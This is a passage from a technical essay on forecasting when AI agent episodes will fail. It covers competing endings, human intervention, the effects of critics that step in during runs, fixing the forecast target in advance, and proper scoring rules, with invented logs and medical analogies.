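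The 2V threshold applies when the only choices are stopping immediately and running to the limit. If the operator can decide again at step 30, they can also run the episode for ten more steps and then stop it. Within those steps 35% of episodes succeed and 15% fail, so this option is worth 0.35V − 0.15C, which is positive when C is below about 2.33V. With C at 2.2V, running to the limit loses 0.05V on average, but running ten more steps and then stopping gains 0.02V. An operator who can reconsider therefore needs forecasts for the time until the next decision as well as for the whole budget.

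### Failure with and without a person stepping in

People often correct or take over deployed agents, so a forecast must specify whether it gives the risk of failure with or without that intervention. In medicine, *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) sets out four ways to define a risk when some patients start a treatment after the forecast.

To apply these to an agent monitor, suppose a supervisor watches the same 1,000 episodes and steps in on 200 of them before any failure. Of those 200, 40 still fail, and 120 would have failed without help. Of the other 800, 130 fail. The last column shows van Geloven and colleagues' results for a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, where the event is death within ten years and the treatment is a kidney transplant.

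| Name in the medical paper | Forecast for an agent monitor | Supervised version of the invented log | Dialysis patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | Failure under the usual handling | (130 + 40) / 1,000 = 17% | 43% |
| While untreated | Failure before anyone steps in | 130 / 1,000 = 13% | 34% |
| Composite | Failure or an intervention | (130 + 200) / 1,000 = 33% | 95% |
| Hypothetical | Failure if nobody ever stepped in | 250 / 1,000 = 25% | 59–62% |

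The forecast under usual handling suits a customer who wants to know how often the supervised service fails. It requires the final outcome of every episode, including those that a person took over. The forecast of failure before anyone steps in estimates how often help comes too late, and the composite estimates how many episodes will need attention or go wrong. For these two, the record can end at the intervention, as long as it includes the time of the intervention. All three forecasts hold only if supervisors keep intervening as they did in the data.

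Van Geloven and colleagues argue that only the fourth forecast can inform the decision whether to intervene. An operator who mistook 17% for the risk of an unsupervised agent might decide that supervision was unnecessary. The failure rate would then rise to 25%, and the forecast would no longer be accurate.

The risk without intervention is the hardest target to estimate from supervised runs. The record must include anything related to failure that led the supervisor to act. Supervisors must also have left some comparable episodes alone. If they always take over after a third failed tool call, for instance, the data don't show what would have happened without the takeover. Finally, the agent must behave under supervision as it would if no help were available.

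Treating an intervention as censoring would underestimate this risk, because the supervisor in the example chose episodes that had a 60% chance of failing. The weights described earlier for censored records can correct the estimate if they use the history behind the supervisor's choices. Dropping the 200 episodes gives 130/800, or 16%, which matches none of the four quantities. Such mistakes are common in medicine. In a review of 16 models of death on dialysis, cited by Van Geloven and colleagues, three models excluded patients who later received a transplant and five did not report how they handled transplants.

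This problem is easier to solve for agents than for patients, because an evaluator can run the same tasks in a test environment with nobody watching. The result applies to deployment only if the test tasks and tools are similar enough to those in deployment.

"Usual handling" may be inconsistent. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, asked three people to mark where someone should have interrupted a coding agent during a run of 56 actions. They had the same instructions but marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, with none marked by all three. Their agreement was barely above chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.047, where 0 means chance and 1 means full agreement). The agent eventually solved the task without interruption. One run is very little evidence, but the intervention policy behind a log could depend partly on who was on duty.

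### Forecasts repeated after an intervention

Forecasting what would happen if nobody ever stepped in may be unrealistic for an operator who will check the episode again in ten steps. Luijken and colleagues discuss this problem for women in labour, where doctors reconsider a caesarean section every hour. One alternative target is the risk if the woman continues with a vaginal delivery for the next hour and then receives usual care. For an agent, this would be the risk of failure if the operator leaves it alone until the next check and then handles it as usual. This target matches the operator's choice, but the forecast again depends on how supervisors behaved in the past.

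Another target assumes a fixed rule, such as performing a caesarean as soon as the baby's heart rate becomes abnormal. For an agent, the rule might be to hand over at the third failed tool call. This forecast does not depend on past policy, but the data must include enough episodes that happened to follow the rule. The operator could also forecast only as far as the next check. Luijken and colleagues suggest that an intermediate outcome may then be more informative than the final one. For a coding agent, the intermediate outcome could be a failed test.

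A forecast made after an intervention can count the benefit twice. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a patient whose blood pressure falls from 140 to 130 after they start medication. A model that includes the full effect of the drug and also uses the lower blood pressure underestimates the patient's risk of heart disease.

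The same can happen to an agent monitor. Suppose a run has a 40% risk of failure, and a warning halves the odds of failure by reducing the agent's tool errors. The risk with a warning is then 25%. If the monitor halves the odds once for the warning and again for the lower error count, it counts the same effect twice and forecasts 14%. Sperrin and colleagues propose that a forecast that assumes an intervention should agree, on average, with the forecast made just after the intervention if nothing else has changed. One of their solutions is to keep using the blood pressure from before the treatment.

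In tests on the records of 4 million people in the UK, this solution removed the inconsistency for blood pressure drugs. It assumes that blood pressure would have stayed the same without treatment. A similar assumption is harder to accept for an agent's error count, which can change within a few steps for reasons unrelated to the warning. It may be better to leave the error count out of the monitor after a warning, although this would lose some accuracy.

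### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Even a correct forecast that an agent will fail without help does not show whether help would work. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic, a model that evaluates an agent's run as it unfolds. The critic ranked failures well but often lowered the agents' success rates once it could intervene.

The researchers trained a small language model, the critic, on 7,636 steps from earlier runs, labelling each run by its final outcome. On tasks it had not seen in training, the critic had an AUROC of 0.936. In the main experiment, it triggered an intervention whenever it forecast a failure probability above 0.6. One kind of intervention, a rollback, undid the agent's last action and let it try again. The other left the action in place and warned the agent it might be failing. The researchers tested each kind with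 and without an adjustment to the critic's probabilities, making four versions. Each episode allowed 15 actions and at most three interventions.

The table gives the success rates of three agents, with and without the critic, on 100 questions from HotPotQA, a benchmark whose questions require several facts.

| Agent | Alone | With the critic: best / worst version | Rollback only on runs that would fail | Better of two unaided runs |
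|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% / 49.7% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% / 66.7% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% / 34.7% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Even with the best version for each agent, the effect ranged from no change to a fall of about 26 points. On GAIA, a set of 30 harder tasks for general assistants, every version lowered the success rate of every agent. The critic helped slightly, by at most 2.8 points, on ALFWorld, a household simulation where the agents failed at least 84% of tasks without the critic.

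Vasudev and colleagues explain these results with a simple formula. Let *p* be the share of tasks that fail without the critic, *r* the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and *d* the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*,

so the intervention helps only if *p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, which puts the break-even point at 82%. The agent failed 89% of those tasks, so the formula correctly predicted a gain. But only about five of the 50 tasks succeed in each pass, so *d* is a very rough estimate.

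The formula also applies to the threshold for a single episode. If *r* and *d* were the same for all episodes, the critic in that pilot should have intervened only when the probability of failure was above 82%, not 60%.

Much of the damage came from interrupting agents that already had the right answer. On HotPotQA, every success that turned into a failure was a run the unaided agent had solved within two steps. One agent, asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, answered correctly at once. After three interventions, it gave Chinese characters instead of the English spelling the question required. MiniMax left 46.1% of questions unanswered with the critic, compared with 3.3% without it.

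The critic's alarms were poor at the chosen threshold, so the experiment does not show that good alarms are useless. In one pass of Qwen over HotPotQA, 78 of the 100 questions drew three interventions each, although the agent alone answered 58 correctly. Even if the 78 included all 42 questions the agent failed alone, they also included at least 36 that it answered correctly. A critic with an AUROC of 0.94 can still raise many false alarms at a particular threshold. Random interventions at the same rate gave a success rate of 49%, compared with 51% for the critic's.

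Perfect forecasts would have avoided those false alarms. The fourth column of the table estimates the effect of such forecasts by counting only interventions on runs that fail without help. This oracle bound is 4.0 to 7.7 points above the unaided agents. Picking the better of two complete, unaided runs would add 6.7 to 11.0 points, but requires a second run and a perfect judge of the results. The oracle bound applies only to this kind of rollback, and a person taking over the task or a more specific correction might rescue many more runs.

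The paper's explanation of why the agents differ is less convincing than the measured fall in success. It attributes MiniMax's collapse to 7.3 disrupted tasks for every recovered one, but its table lists 62 disruptions and 61 recoveries across HotPotQA and GAIA. For GLM, the table lists 13 disruptions and 58 recoveries, which would be a clear gain, yet GLM's success rate did not rise on either benchmark. Some tasks would also change outcome between two runs without the critic, so we cannot attribute every change between matched runs to the critic.

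Stopping a run is easier to evaluate than repairing it. The operator knows what happens after a stop, so they can test a stopping rule by replaying logged runs. Testing a warning to the agent requires new runs, because the logs don't show how the agent would have responded.

Checking the monitor's accuracy after deployment is not enough either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) shows that a medical model can cause harm while its AUROC stays the same or rises. Suppose that agents succeed on 70% of short tasks and 40% of long ones when a person helps with both, and that the two kinds are equally common. An operator then uses the forecasts to reserve help for short tasks, and success on long tasks falls to 20%. Overall success drops from 55% to 45%, but the AUROC of a monitor that only distinguishes short from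 long tasks rises from 0.65 to 0.75.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simplified setting in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes. A monitor that prevents failures should therefore appear to overestimate the risk of failure after deployment. To measure whether a model helps, they recommend randomly giving it to some medical staff and not others. Agent operators can usually randomise individual episodes, which is simpler. If reviewers might apply what they learn from the monitor to episodes without it, the operator should randomise reviewers instead.

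## Why the target is fixed before any model is fitted

A team forecasting failures can choose a target based on the decision at hand and then look for a model. If it instead fits a promising model first and works out afterwards what the model forecasts, the model will usually do well on some measure, but that result may be due to chance and may not be relevant to the decision.

### From the target to the training data

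To fit and choose a model, a team needs rows of data, a label for each row, a training loss and a score for comparing the candidates. All of these depend on the target. The table shows the invented log prepared for five targets. The last column gives the best forecast from a model with no features, which outputs the same number for every row.

| Target (invented log) | Rows | Labels | Best single forecast |
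|---|---|---|---|
| Failure by step 40, from the start | 1,000 | 250 positive | 25.0% |
| Failure within ten steps of the start | 1,000 | 50 positive | 5.0% |
| Failure hazard per block | 2,520 | 250 positive | 9.9% |
| Failure within 20 steps, from steps 0, 10 and 20 | 2,280 | 402 positive | 17.6% |
| Time to failure among episodes that failed | 250 | Step of the failure | 24.7 steps |

An episode that fails at step 30 is a positive example if the target is failure by step 40, but a negative example if the target is failure within ten steps. A successful episode provides only negative examples in the first four data sets and does not appear in the last.

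Cui observes that common survival estimators differ mainly in who counts as at risk, which event they count and what arithmetic they apply. The risk set and the event are part of the target, so defining the target already settles much of the analysis.

The loss can also change the target without anyone intending it. A model that minimises squared error on the 250 failure times forecasts their mean, 24.7 steps, while one that minimises absolute error forecasts their median, 20 steps.

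Teams still have some freedom in training. In the tokamak comparison, the best training windows were longer than the deadline for the alarms. Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020) found in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts* that training a model on the score used to judge it helps only if the model is sufficiently compatible with the process that produced the data. The target therefore has to specify how forecasts are finally scored, but a team may train on any labels that improve that score.

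### Models that bring their own target

Suppose a team fits three models to the invented log, again without features: a whole-run classifier for whether an episode fails by step 40, a Cox model that treats success as censoring, and a classifier for failure within ten steps. Even if all three fit perfectly, their failure forecasts for a new episode are 25.0%, 41.9% and 5.0%.

None of these forecasts is a mistake, because each model predicts a different target. The team might try to choose a model by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise). Lower scores are better.

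| Model (invented log) | Forecast | Brier score for failure within ten steps | Brier score for failure by step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step classifier | 5.0% | 0.048 | 0.228 |
| Whole-run classifier | 25.0% | 0.088 | 0.188 |
| Cox model, success as censoring | 41.9% | 0.183 | 0.216 |

The ten-step classifier ranks first for one outcome and last for the other. The Cox model ranks first for neither, because its 41.9% estimate assumes that success cannot end an episode. The three models can't be ranked against each other until the team decides which outcome matters.

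In *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the FDA advises drug companies to define the target before a trial begins and then choose an analysis that suits it, rather than letting the data collection or the method of analysis determine the target. The document is the US edition of a guideline completed in 2019 by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body of regulators and drug companies. The guidance is not binding, and it concerns the effects of treatments rather than forecasts. But Luijken and colleagues give the same advice for prediction models that inform interventions, while noting that different targets sometimes produce similar risks. A team cannot know whether this is true in its own case until it has defined the targets and compared them.

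### A perfect ranking that points the wrong way

A team could rescale a forecast that is too high or too low, but rescaling does not help when two targets rank the same tasks differently.

In an invented set of 1,000 tasks, the agent behaves on half of them like agent A from the section on cumulative incidence, failing with probability 0.02 and succeeding with probability 0.08 at each step. On the other half it behaves like agent B, for which both probabilities are 0.01. A monitor distinguishes the two types of task without error and gives A-type tasks the higher score because their failure hazard is twice as high, so it ranks the tasks perfectly by failure hazard.

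| Invented mixture of tasks | Failure within 10 steps | Failure within 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| A-type tasks that fail | 65 of 500 | 99 of 500 |
| B-type tasks that fail | 46 of 500 | 139 of 500 |
| AUROC with A-type tasks ranked higher | 0.549 | 0.445 |
| AUROC with B-type tasks ranked higher | 0.451 | 0.555 |

With only two score values, and ties counted as half, the AUROC is

½ + ½ × (share of failed tasks that are A-type − share of other tasks that are A-type).

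A-type tasks make up 58.7% of the failures within ten steps and 48.9% of the other tasks, so ranking A-type tasks as more likely to fail gives an AUC of 0.549. For failure within 40 steps, they make up 41.6% of the failures and 52.6% of the other tasks, and the same ranking gives an AUC of 0.445, which is worse than ranking the tasks at random.

The AUROCs are all close to 0.5 because chance decides most of what happens within each kind of task, but the best order for one target is the worst for the other. More data would only make the estimate of this reversal more precise, and the monitor's recognition of tasks cannot be improved.

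If an operator had enough reviewers to watch half of the tasks and assigned them to the A-type tasks, the reviewers would cover 59% of the failures in the first ten steps but only 42% of the failures within 40 steps.

### Choosing the target after seeing the results

A team that has not fixed its target can make either order in this example the winner by choosing which horizon to report. Both results would be true and would replicate, but a reader who saw only one would not know about the other.

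When the differences are small, a team can also find a winner where none exists. Suppose it compares a new monitor with an old one on five targets, and the two are in fact equally good on all five. Each comparison has a 5% chance of wrongly favouring the new monitor. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one apparent win is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%.

Five targets computed from the same episodes will usually be positively correlated, which lowers the figure. If the test statistics are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 17%. With a correlation of 0.9, it is still about 9%. It falls to 5% only if the five comparisons always agree, which would make four of the targets redundant.

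Five types of target, three window lengths and two ways of treating an exhausted budget make 30 possible targets. If each were tested independently with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false win would be 79%. A team can report such a win without any dishonesty, by trying several reasonable definitions and writing up the one that "worked".

Choosing the target with the most favourable result also exaggerates the new monitor's advantage. If the true AUROC difference is zero on each of five targets, and the measured differences are independent with a standard error of two percentage points, the largest will favour the new monitor by 2.3 points on average.

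A team can correct for this by testing each of the five targets at the 1% level, which keeps the overall chance of a false win below 5%. But it then needs about 1.6 times as many episodes to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same real difference on a given target. The FDA requires no particular correction in its guidance, but it expects anyone running a trial with several targets to address the problem. Naming one primary target in advance does this with the fewest episodes. The team can still report the other four, as long as none of them can replace the primary target after the team has seen the scores.

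### Fitting the whole distribution instead

The main objection to fixing the target first is that it is unnecessary, because a team could fit a model of when and how episodes end and calculate whichever target it needs later.

Bühler and colleagues note that the hazards of all possible transitions fully define a process, and that quantities such as the cumulative incidence follow from them. A model with the correct values of both hazards for each kind of task in the mixture would calculate a higher ten-step risk for A-type tasks and a higher 40-step risk for B-type tasks, so it would rank the tasks correctly at both horizons even though the order reverses. The example therefore shows only that no single score can serve both horizons.

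Predicting a whole distribution mainly lets a team postpone choosing the horizon and choosing between a probability and a time. The team still has to decide first which event counts as the failure, whether to measure time in steps or tokens, and how to treat runs that end in other ways. A team that models only the failure hazard cannot recover the 25.0% incidence later, and a model fitted to supervised runs may be unable to estimate the risk in unsupervised runs.

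Postponing the choice of horizon is harder when the forecast uses information that changes during the episode. A hazard that depends on the number of tool errors so far gives only the risk at the next step. To forecast 20 steps ahead, the team also has to model how many more errors the agent will make, or fit a landmark model for that horizon.

Model assumptions can also make a distribution accurate for one target and poor for another. If a team fits constant hazards to the four blocks of the invented log, the failure hazard is 250/2,520 per block and the success hazard is 630/2,520 per block.

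| Failure by the end of | Constant-hazard model | Invented log |
|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| Step 40 | 23.3% | 25.0% |

Someone who checked only the 40-step forecast might accept this model, even though its ten-step risk is twice the true value. Giving each block its own hazard fixes the problem here. If the model uses features, though, it must also get each feature's effect right at every step.

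A more flexible target needs more data. The log has 250 failures, so estimating a separate hazard for each of 40 steps would leave about six failures per step, before the team adds any features. A classifier for failure by step 40 uses all 250 to learn one probability. If the ten-step risk matters most, the team may do better by focusing its limited data on that risk, as the methods with smoothed labels did for short deadlines in the tokamak comparison.

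The objection is weakest when a team has to choose between two fitted distributions. The team will normally use a proper scoring rule, a score on which no forecaster can expect to do better than by stating the true distribution. All such scores favour the true distribution if it is among the candidates, but they may rank imperfect candidates differently. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that even infinite data would not remove these differences, and conclude that the score must suit the application. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) similarly concludes that no definitive ranking of imperfect forecasts is possible without some further measure of quality.

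Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) give a worked example in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, although they use it mainly to show the danger of improper scores. They simulated 10,000 products, each with a lifetime equal to the sum of three random periods, measured in months. Their invented forecasters know different parts of this sum.

| Forecaster | Knows | Forecast of the unknown part | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
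|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hannah | First two periods | Correct | 0.495 | 0.992 |
| Muli | First period | Correct | 0.949 | 1.858 |
| Omar | First two periods | Three times too long on average | 1.001 | 1.429 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for failure by every possible deadline. The logarithmic score depends only on how much probability the forecast placed around the actual failure time. Both scores are proper, and lower values are better. Hannah ranks first on both, but Omar does better than Muli on the logarithmic score and worse on the CRPS. Taggart and colleagues found each difference to be statistically significant.

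A team choosing between Muli and Omar would have to decide which errors matter, based on the decision the forecast is for. If the forecast will trigger a call to a reviewer, the relevant errors are those in the predicted risk over the reviewer's window. The CRPS gives every deadline equal weight, which suits few operators. An improper score can do more harm. One that Taggart and colleagues tested ranked Hannah below a forecaster who had the same information but expected the third period to be half its true length.

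Some targets also cannot be scored with the data a team plans to collect. Taggart and colleagues prove that when a fixed limit cuts off the record, sound scores exist for quantiles but not for the mean time to an event. As the section on remaining time explained, that mean depends on what happens after the limit. A team that commits to predicting the mean episode length without a limit, but stops every test at step 40, will find out too late that it cannot check its predictions.

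Modelling the whole distribution is still sensible for an operator with several decisions to make. The team needs a primary target for choosing between versions of the model, and should check the fit at each horizon someone will use.

### Room to explore

Researchers often learn which failures matter only by reading logs, so forbidding them to change the target would lead to precise forecasts of the wrong failures. The ICH guideline does not forbid such changes. The FDA describes choosing a target as usually iterative, since a relevant target may turn out to be impossible to estimate reliably, and it does not require companies to document a target for every exploratory analysis.

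Separate data protects the final comparison. In medicine, the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) defines evaluation data as data that nobody used to train, tune or select a model. Choosing a target by looking at how well the models do is also a form of selection, so the same separation should apply. A team can try all 30 target combinations on one set of tasks, pick one, and test it on tasks it has not yet looked at. The chance of a false win on the new tasks is then back to 5%.

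Changes after that point need a dated amendment that gives the old target, the new one, the reason and the results the team had already seen. The reason matters. A team might lengthen the window from five steps to twelve because it learned that reviewers need eight steps to take over a run instead of three, which favours no particular model. Making the same change because the new monitor does better with twelve steps favours that monitor, even if the amendment is dated.

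If a team changes the target after seeing results on the evaluation tasks, it should report both the old and new targets, label the new one as chosen afterwards, and test it on fresh tasks. The FDA similarly asks trial reports to state whether researchers planned each analysis in advance, added it while still blind to the treatment groups, or added it afterwards. It also warns that changing a target during a trial can reduce the credibility of the result. Agent developers can recover from such a change more easily than clinical researchers because they can often generate new episodes in days. But if the team chose the new target because of how the models did on the old tasks, rerunning those tasks is not enough.

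### A one-page specification

The ICH guideline lists five attributes that are a starting point for defining a target: the treatments, the population, the variable measured for each patient, how to handle events that interfere with that variable, and a summary over the population. For a forecast, the agent version and any outside help replace the treatments, and the summary is usually a probability.

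The attribute on interfering events is the most useful for agents, because it requires the analyst to decide how to treat other endings. Deng and colleagues described the guideline's strategies for time-to-event outcomes, and three of them give different probabilities of failure by step 40 in the invented log. A composite strategy counts another ending as a failure, which gives 37.0% when that ending is an exhausted budget. A while-on-treatment strategy counts a failure only if no other ending came first, which gives the cumulative incidence of 25.0%. A hypothetical strategy estimates the probability of failure if success could not end an episode, which is 41.9% under the independence assumption.

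Censoring is not one of these events. Deng and colleagues leave it out of the definition because a missing outcome does not change what the team wants to know. A 40-step limit therefore belongs in the target only if the deployed agent also has it. If the limit exists only in the tests, it belongs in the analysis plan.

Applying the attributes takes judgement even in the field they were written for. Six years after the guideline was completed, *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025) listed topics in the guideline that still needed clarification.

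A forecast also needs details that a comparison of treatments does not, such as when someone will use it and what information will be available then. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist for reporting medical prediction models, covers several of these. Collins and colleagues ask researchers to define the outcome and its time horizon, explain why they chose that outcome, state how and when they measured each predictor, describe any treatments received, and justify their performance measures. If judging the outcome takes interpretation, researchers should also describe who judged it.

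The checklist covers what researchers report, not how they build a model. Researchers who wrote no protocol can comply by stating that they had none, so a complete report does not prove that they chose the target before fitting a model. A dated specification shows that they had chosen the target by that date.

The following specification is for a hypothetical coding agent whose 40-step budget also applies in deployment. The forecast will help an on-call engineer decide whether to look at a running episode.

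| Item | Entry for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Population | Bug reports from the company's own repositories, sampled at random, with one run per report |
| Agent version | One named model with fixed instructions and tools, which knows its budget |
| Event | The agent stops and a hidden set of tests finds the bug still present |
| Clock | Steps, each with one action by the agent |
| Other endings | Success, a safe stop and an exhausted budget each have their own code and count as not failing |
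| Forecast times | After steps 10, 20 and 30, for episodes still running |
| Information allowed | The bug report and everything logged up to the forecast, but no test results or labels added later |
| Horizon | The next ten steps, because the engineer needs five steps to take over |
| Intervention assumption | Nobody helps or stops the agent within the horizon |
| Primary score | Brier score at each forecast time, averaged over the three times, on unopened tasks |
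| Secondary targets | Success within ten steps, and failure by step 40 |
| Date and changes | Signed before the first model is fitted, with every later change listed |

The team would also need a rule for incomplete records. If the agent's own output crashes the software, the episode should count as a failure, but an outage unrelated to the agent leaves the outcome missing.

With these entries, the invented log yields 1,520 rows, of which 200 are positive. The risks at the three forecast times are 10%, 15% and 20%. Forecasting from the step number alone would give a Brier score of 0.126, so a monitor must score below that to be useful.

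Changing one entry can change these numbers considerably. For example, counting an exhausted budget as a failure would raise the risk at step 30 from 20% to 70%. If two reports differ in this way, an engineer can compare their specifications line by line before concluding that one of the models is wrong.

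## Scoring and reporting forecasts for the chosen target

The chosen target determines most of the scoring. Each target needs a main score for choosing between models and another check to help explain the result.

| Target | Main score | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-horizon risk | Brier score at the horizon | Forecast against observed failure rate |
| Cause-specific hazard | Log-likelihood over steps | Expected against observed failures at each step |
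| Cumulative incidence | Log or Brier score at several steps | Average forecast curve against the observed curve |
| Remaining time | Quantile or interval score | Share of intervals that contain the true time, and their width |
| Landmark risk | Brier score at each landmark | Number still running and calibration at each landmark |

### What makes a score proper

No forecaster can expect to beat the true probability on a proper score. For the Brier score, this follows from a line of algebra. If an episode fails with probability *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is

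*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The first term comes from chance and is the same for every forecast. The second is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so any other forecast does worse, which makes the score *strictly* proper.

The average absolute error is similar but improper. In the invented log, where 25.0% of episodes fail by step 40, forecasting 25% for every episode gives an average absolute error of 0.375, while forecasting 0% gives 0.25. A team that chose models by this measure would therefore prefer a model that always forecasts 0% to one that always forecasts 25%.

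AUROC has a different weakness, because it depends only on the order of the forecasts. Treating successes as censoring gives a forecast of 41.9% for every episode, when the correct forecast is 25.0%. Both forecasts have an AUROC of 0.5 because neither ranks any episode above another, but the Brier score is 0.216 for the incorrect forecast and 0.188 for the correct one.

Forecasts that do rank episodes can have the same problem. In the earlier tool-error example, 480 episodes were running at step 20. The 120 with a recent error had a 50% risk of failing by step 40, and the other 360 had a risk of about 17%.

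| Forecast at step 20 (invented log) | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% for every episode | 0.500 | 0.188 |
| 50% after an error, 17% otherwise | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 25% after an error, 8% otherwise | 0.667 | 0.188 |

Halving every predicted risk leaves the AUROC unchanged but removes the whole improvement in the Brier score. Calibration alone is also not enough, because the forecast of 25% for every episode is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help an operator decide which episode to look at.

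Whether a forecast needs to be calibrated depends on how it will be used. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studies models that estimate whether a partly written solution will end in a correct answer. Picking the best of several attempts only requires ranking them, but deciding how many to keep requires accurate probabilities.

An AUROC also requires defining which cases count as non-failures. *The Loss or the Architecture?* uses an AUROC that compares failures only with cases still running at the horizon. At step 40 of the invented log, this AUROC would compare the 250 failures with the 120 exhausted episodes and exclude all 630 successes.

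Brier scores for different targets are not comparable, because rarer events give lower scores. Always forecasting the overall failure rate scores 0.048 for failure within ten steps of the start and 0.188 for failure by step 40. Reporting the improvement over this kind of baseline is clearer. For the correct tool-error forecast, the improvement is 11%.

### Scores when some outcomes are missing

The censoring weights used earlier to estimate a risk also apply to the Brier score. The squared error of each episode with a settled label gets weight 1/*G*, where *G* is the probability that its record would have lasted long enough to settle the label. All other episodes get zero weight.

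In the variant of the log where a coin toss gave half the episodes a longer budget, the weighted 20-step risk at step 30 was 32.5%, and dropping the 60 cut-off episodes gave 35%. A forecast of 32.5% has a weighted Brier score of 0.2194, slightly better than the 0.2200 for 35%. If the evaluator drops the cut-off episodes from the score, the 35% forecast does better, with 0.2275 against 0.2281. The differences are small, but an evaluator who drops these episodes will tend to favour models whose developers made the same mistake.

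The weighted score is proper only if the weights are correct. *The Loss or the Architecture?* compared three ways of estimating such weights for training. A Cox model of censoring gave a usable fit in only 35 of 94 combinations of dataset and network. In 11 of those 35, it led to forecasts with far larger errors than Kaplan–Meier weights did. Separate Kaplan–Meier estimates for groups of similar cases worked in 93 combinations and gave nearly the same results as a single estimate for all cases. Grouping is a sensible starting point for agents whose budgets depend on the kind of task, as long as budgets also vary within each group.

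### Hazards, incidence curves and remaining time

The log-likelihood of a hazard model scores the rows described earlier, one for each step of each episode. If the forecast hazard is *h*, a row with a failure adds −ln *h* to the penalty and a row without one adds −ln(1 − *h*). An episode adds no rows after its record breaks off, so this score needs no weights if censoring is independent. In the invented log, the four block hazards of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% give a total penalty of 781.6, compared with 814.8 for a constant hazard of 9.9%.

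The penalty is infinite if an episode fails after a forecast of 0%. Evaluators therefore set a minimum forecast, such as the 10⁻⁸ in *The Loss or the Architecture?*, which limits the penalty for one failure to 18.4. They should report this minimum, because a few confident mistakes can dominate the average penalty.

A model can score well on the failure hazard and still produce a poor incidence curve, because the curve also depends on how quickly episodes succeed. *Teaching Models To Survive* (Alberge, Maladière and colleagues, 2024) proposed a log score for the incidence curves of all endings together. Applied to an agent's episodes at step *t*, the score works as follows.

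| State of the episode at step *t* | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Failed at step *u* | −ln(forecast probability of failure by *t*) / *G*(*u*) |
| Succeeded at step *u* | −ln(forecast probability of success by *t*) / *G*(*u*) |
| Still running | −ln(forecast probability of still running) / *G*(*t*) |
| Record broke off earlier | 0 |

An episode that fails at step *u* is still under observation at that step with probability *G*(*u*). If it is, the score weights it by 1/*G*(*u*). Each failure therefore counts once on average, and the expected penalty is the same as with complete records. Alberge and colleagues prove that the score is strictly proper at any fixed horizon if the weights are correct.

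The forecasts for all endings must add up to 100%, which rules out the mistaken pair of 41.9% failure and 72.9% success because it adds up to 114.8%. A forecast can also do well at one horizon and badly at another. At step 40 of the invented log, the true probabilities score 0.892 and the constant-hazard model scores 0.905. At step 10, the scores are 0.613 and 0.667, a gap about four times as large. An average over all horizons is a reasonable summary, but a team should also report the score at the horizon someone will use.

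Absolute error is a proper score for forecasts of the median remaining time, although it is improper for probability forecasts. Other quantiles need the unequal penalties for late and early forecasts described earlier. If the record stops at a limit, the evaluator can cap both the forecast and the true time at that limit. Episodes that never fail then count as reaching the limit.

An interval needs a score that penalises both width and misses. For an 80% interval, a standard choice is the width plus ten times the distance by which the true time falls outside the interval. The correct 80% interval for agent B's remaining time is 6 to 114 steps, and its expected penalty is about 161. The interval that does best on the *BAGEN* score is 40 to 65 steps, and its expected penalty is about 282.

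### Does the loss matter more than the architecture?

Developers of survival models often introduce a new network together with a new training loss, so a good result could come from either. *The Loss or the Architecture?*, published in October 2026, tested every combination of three losses and four networks. The losses were the likelihood of the hazards, that likelihood plus a term for ranking cases correctly, and the incidence score of Alberge and colleagues. Each combination had the same tuning budget on 20 datasets, ten of which had competing endings.

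Each model was scored by its proportional reduction in the time-averaged Brier score, compared with an incidence curve that ignores all features. These scores were then used to calculate the gap between the best and worst loss for a fixed network, and between the best and worst network for a fixed loss.

| Datasets | Median gap between losses | Median gap between networks |
|---|---|---|
| With competing endings | 0.053 | 0.027 |
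| With one kind of ending | 0.072 | 0.086 |

With competing endings, the choice of loss mattered about twice as much as the choice of network. The incidence score was the best loss on all 20 datasets. Replacing the original loss with it in DeepHit, an established model, raised the median improvement on the datasets with competing endings from 0.12 to 0.26. The incidence score was also the best loss on three sets of pathology images, although the choice of network mattered much more there.

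The factor of two is rough. With competing endings, the middle half of the gaps ran from 0.020 to 0.084 for losses and from 0.021 to 0.062 for networks, and a different selection of losses or networks could change the ratio. The winning loss also has an advantage in this test because it targets the incidence curve directly and uses the same kind of censoring weights as the final score. That supports training on the quantity a team will be judged on, at least when the data allow it. Being proper was not enough, since the hazard likelihood is also strictly proper and did clearly worse.

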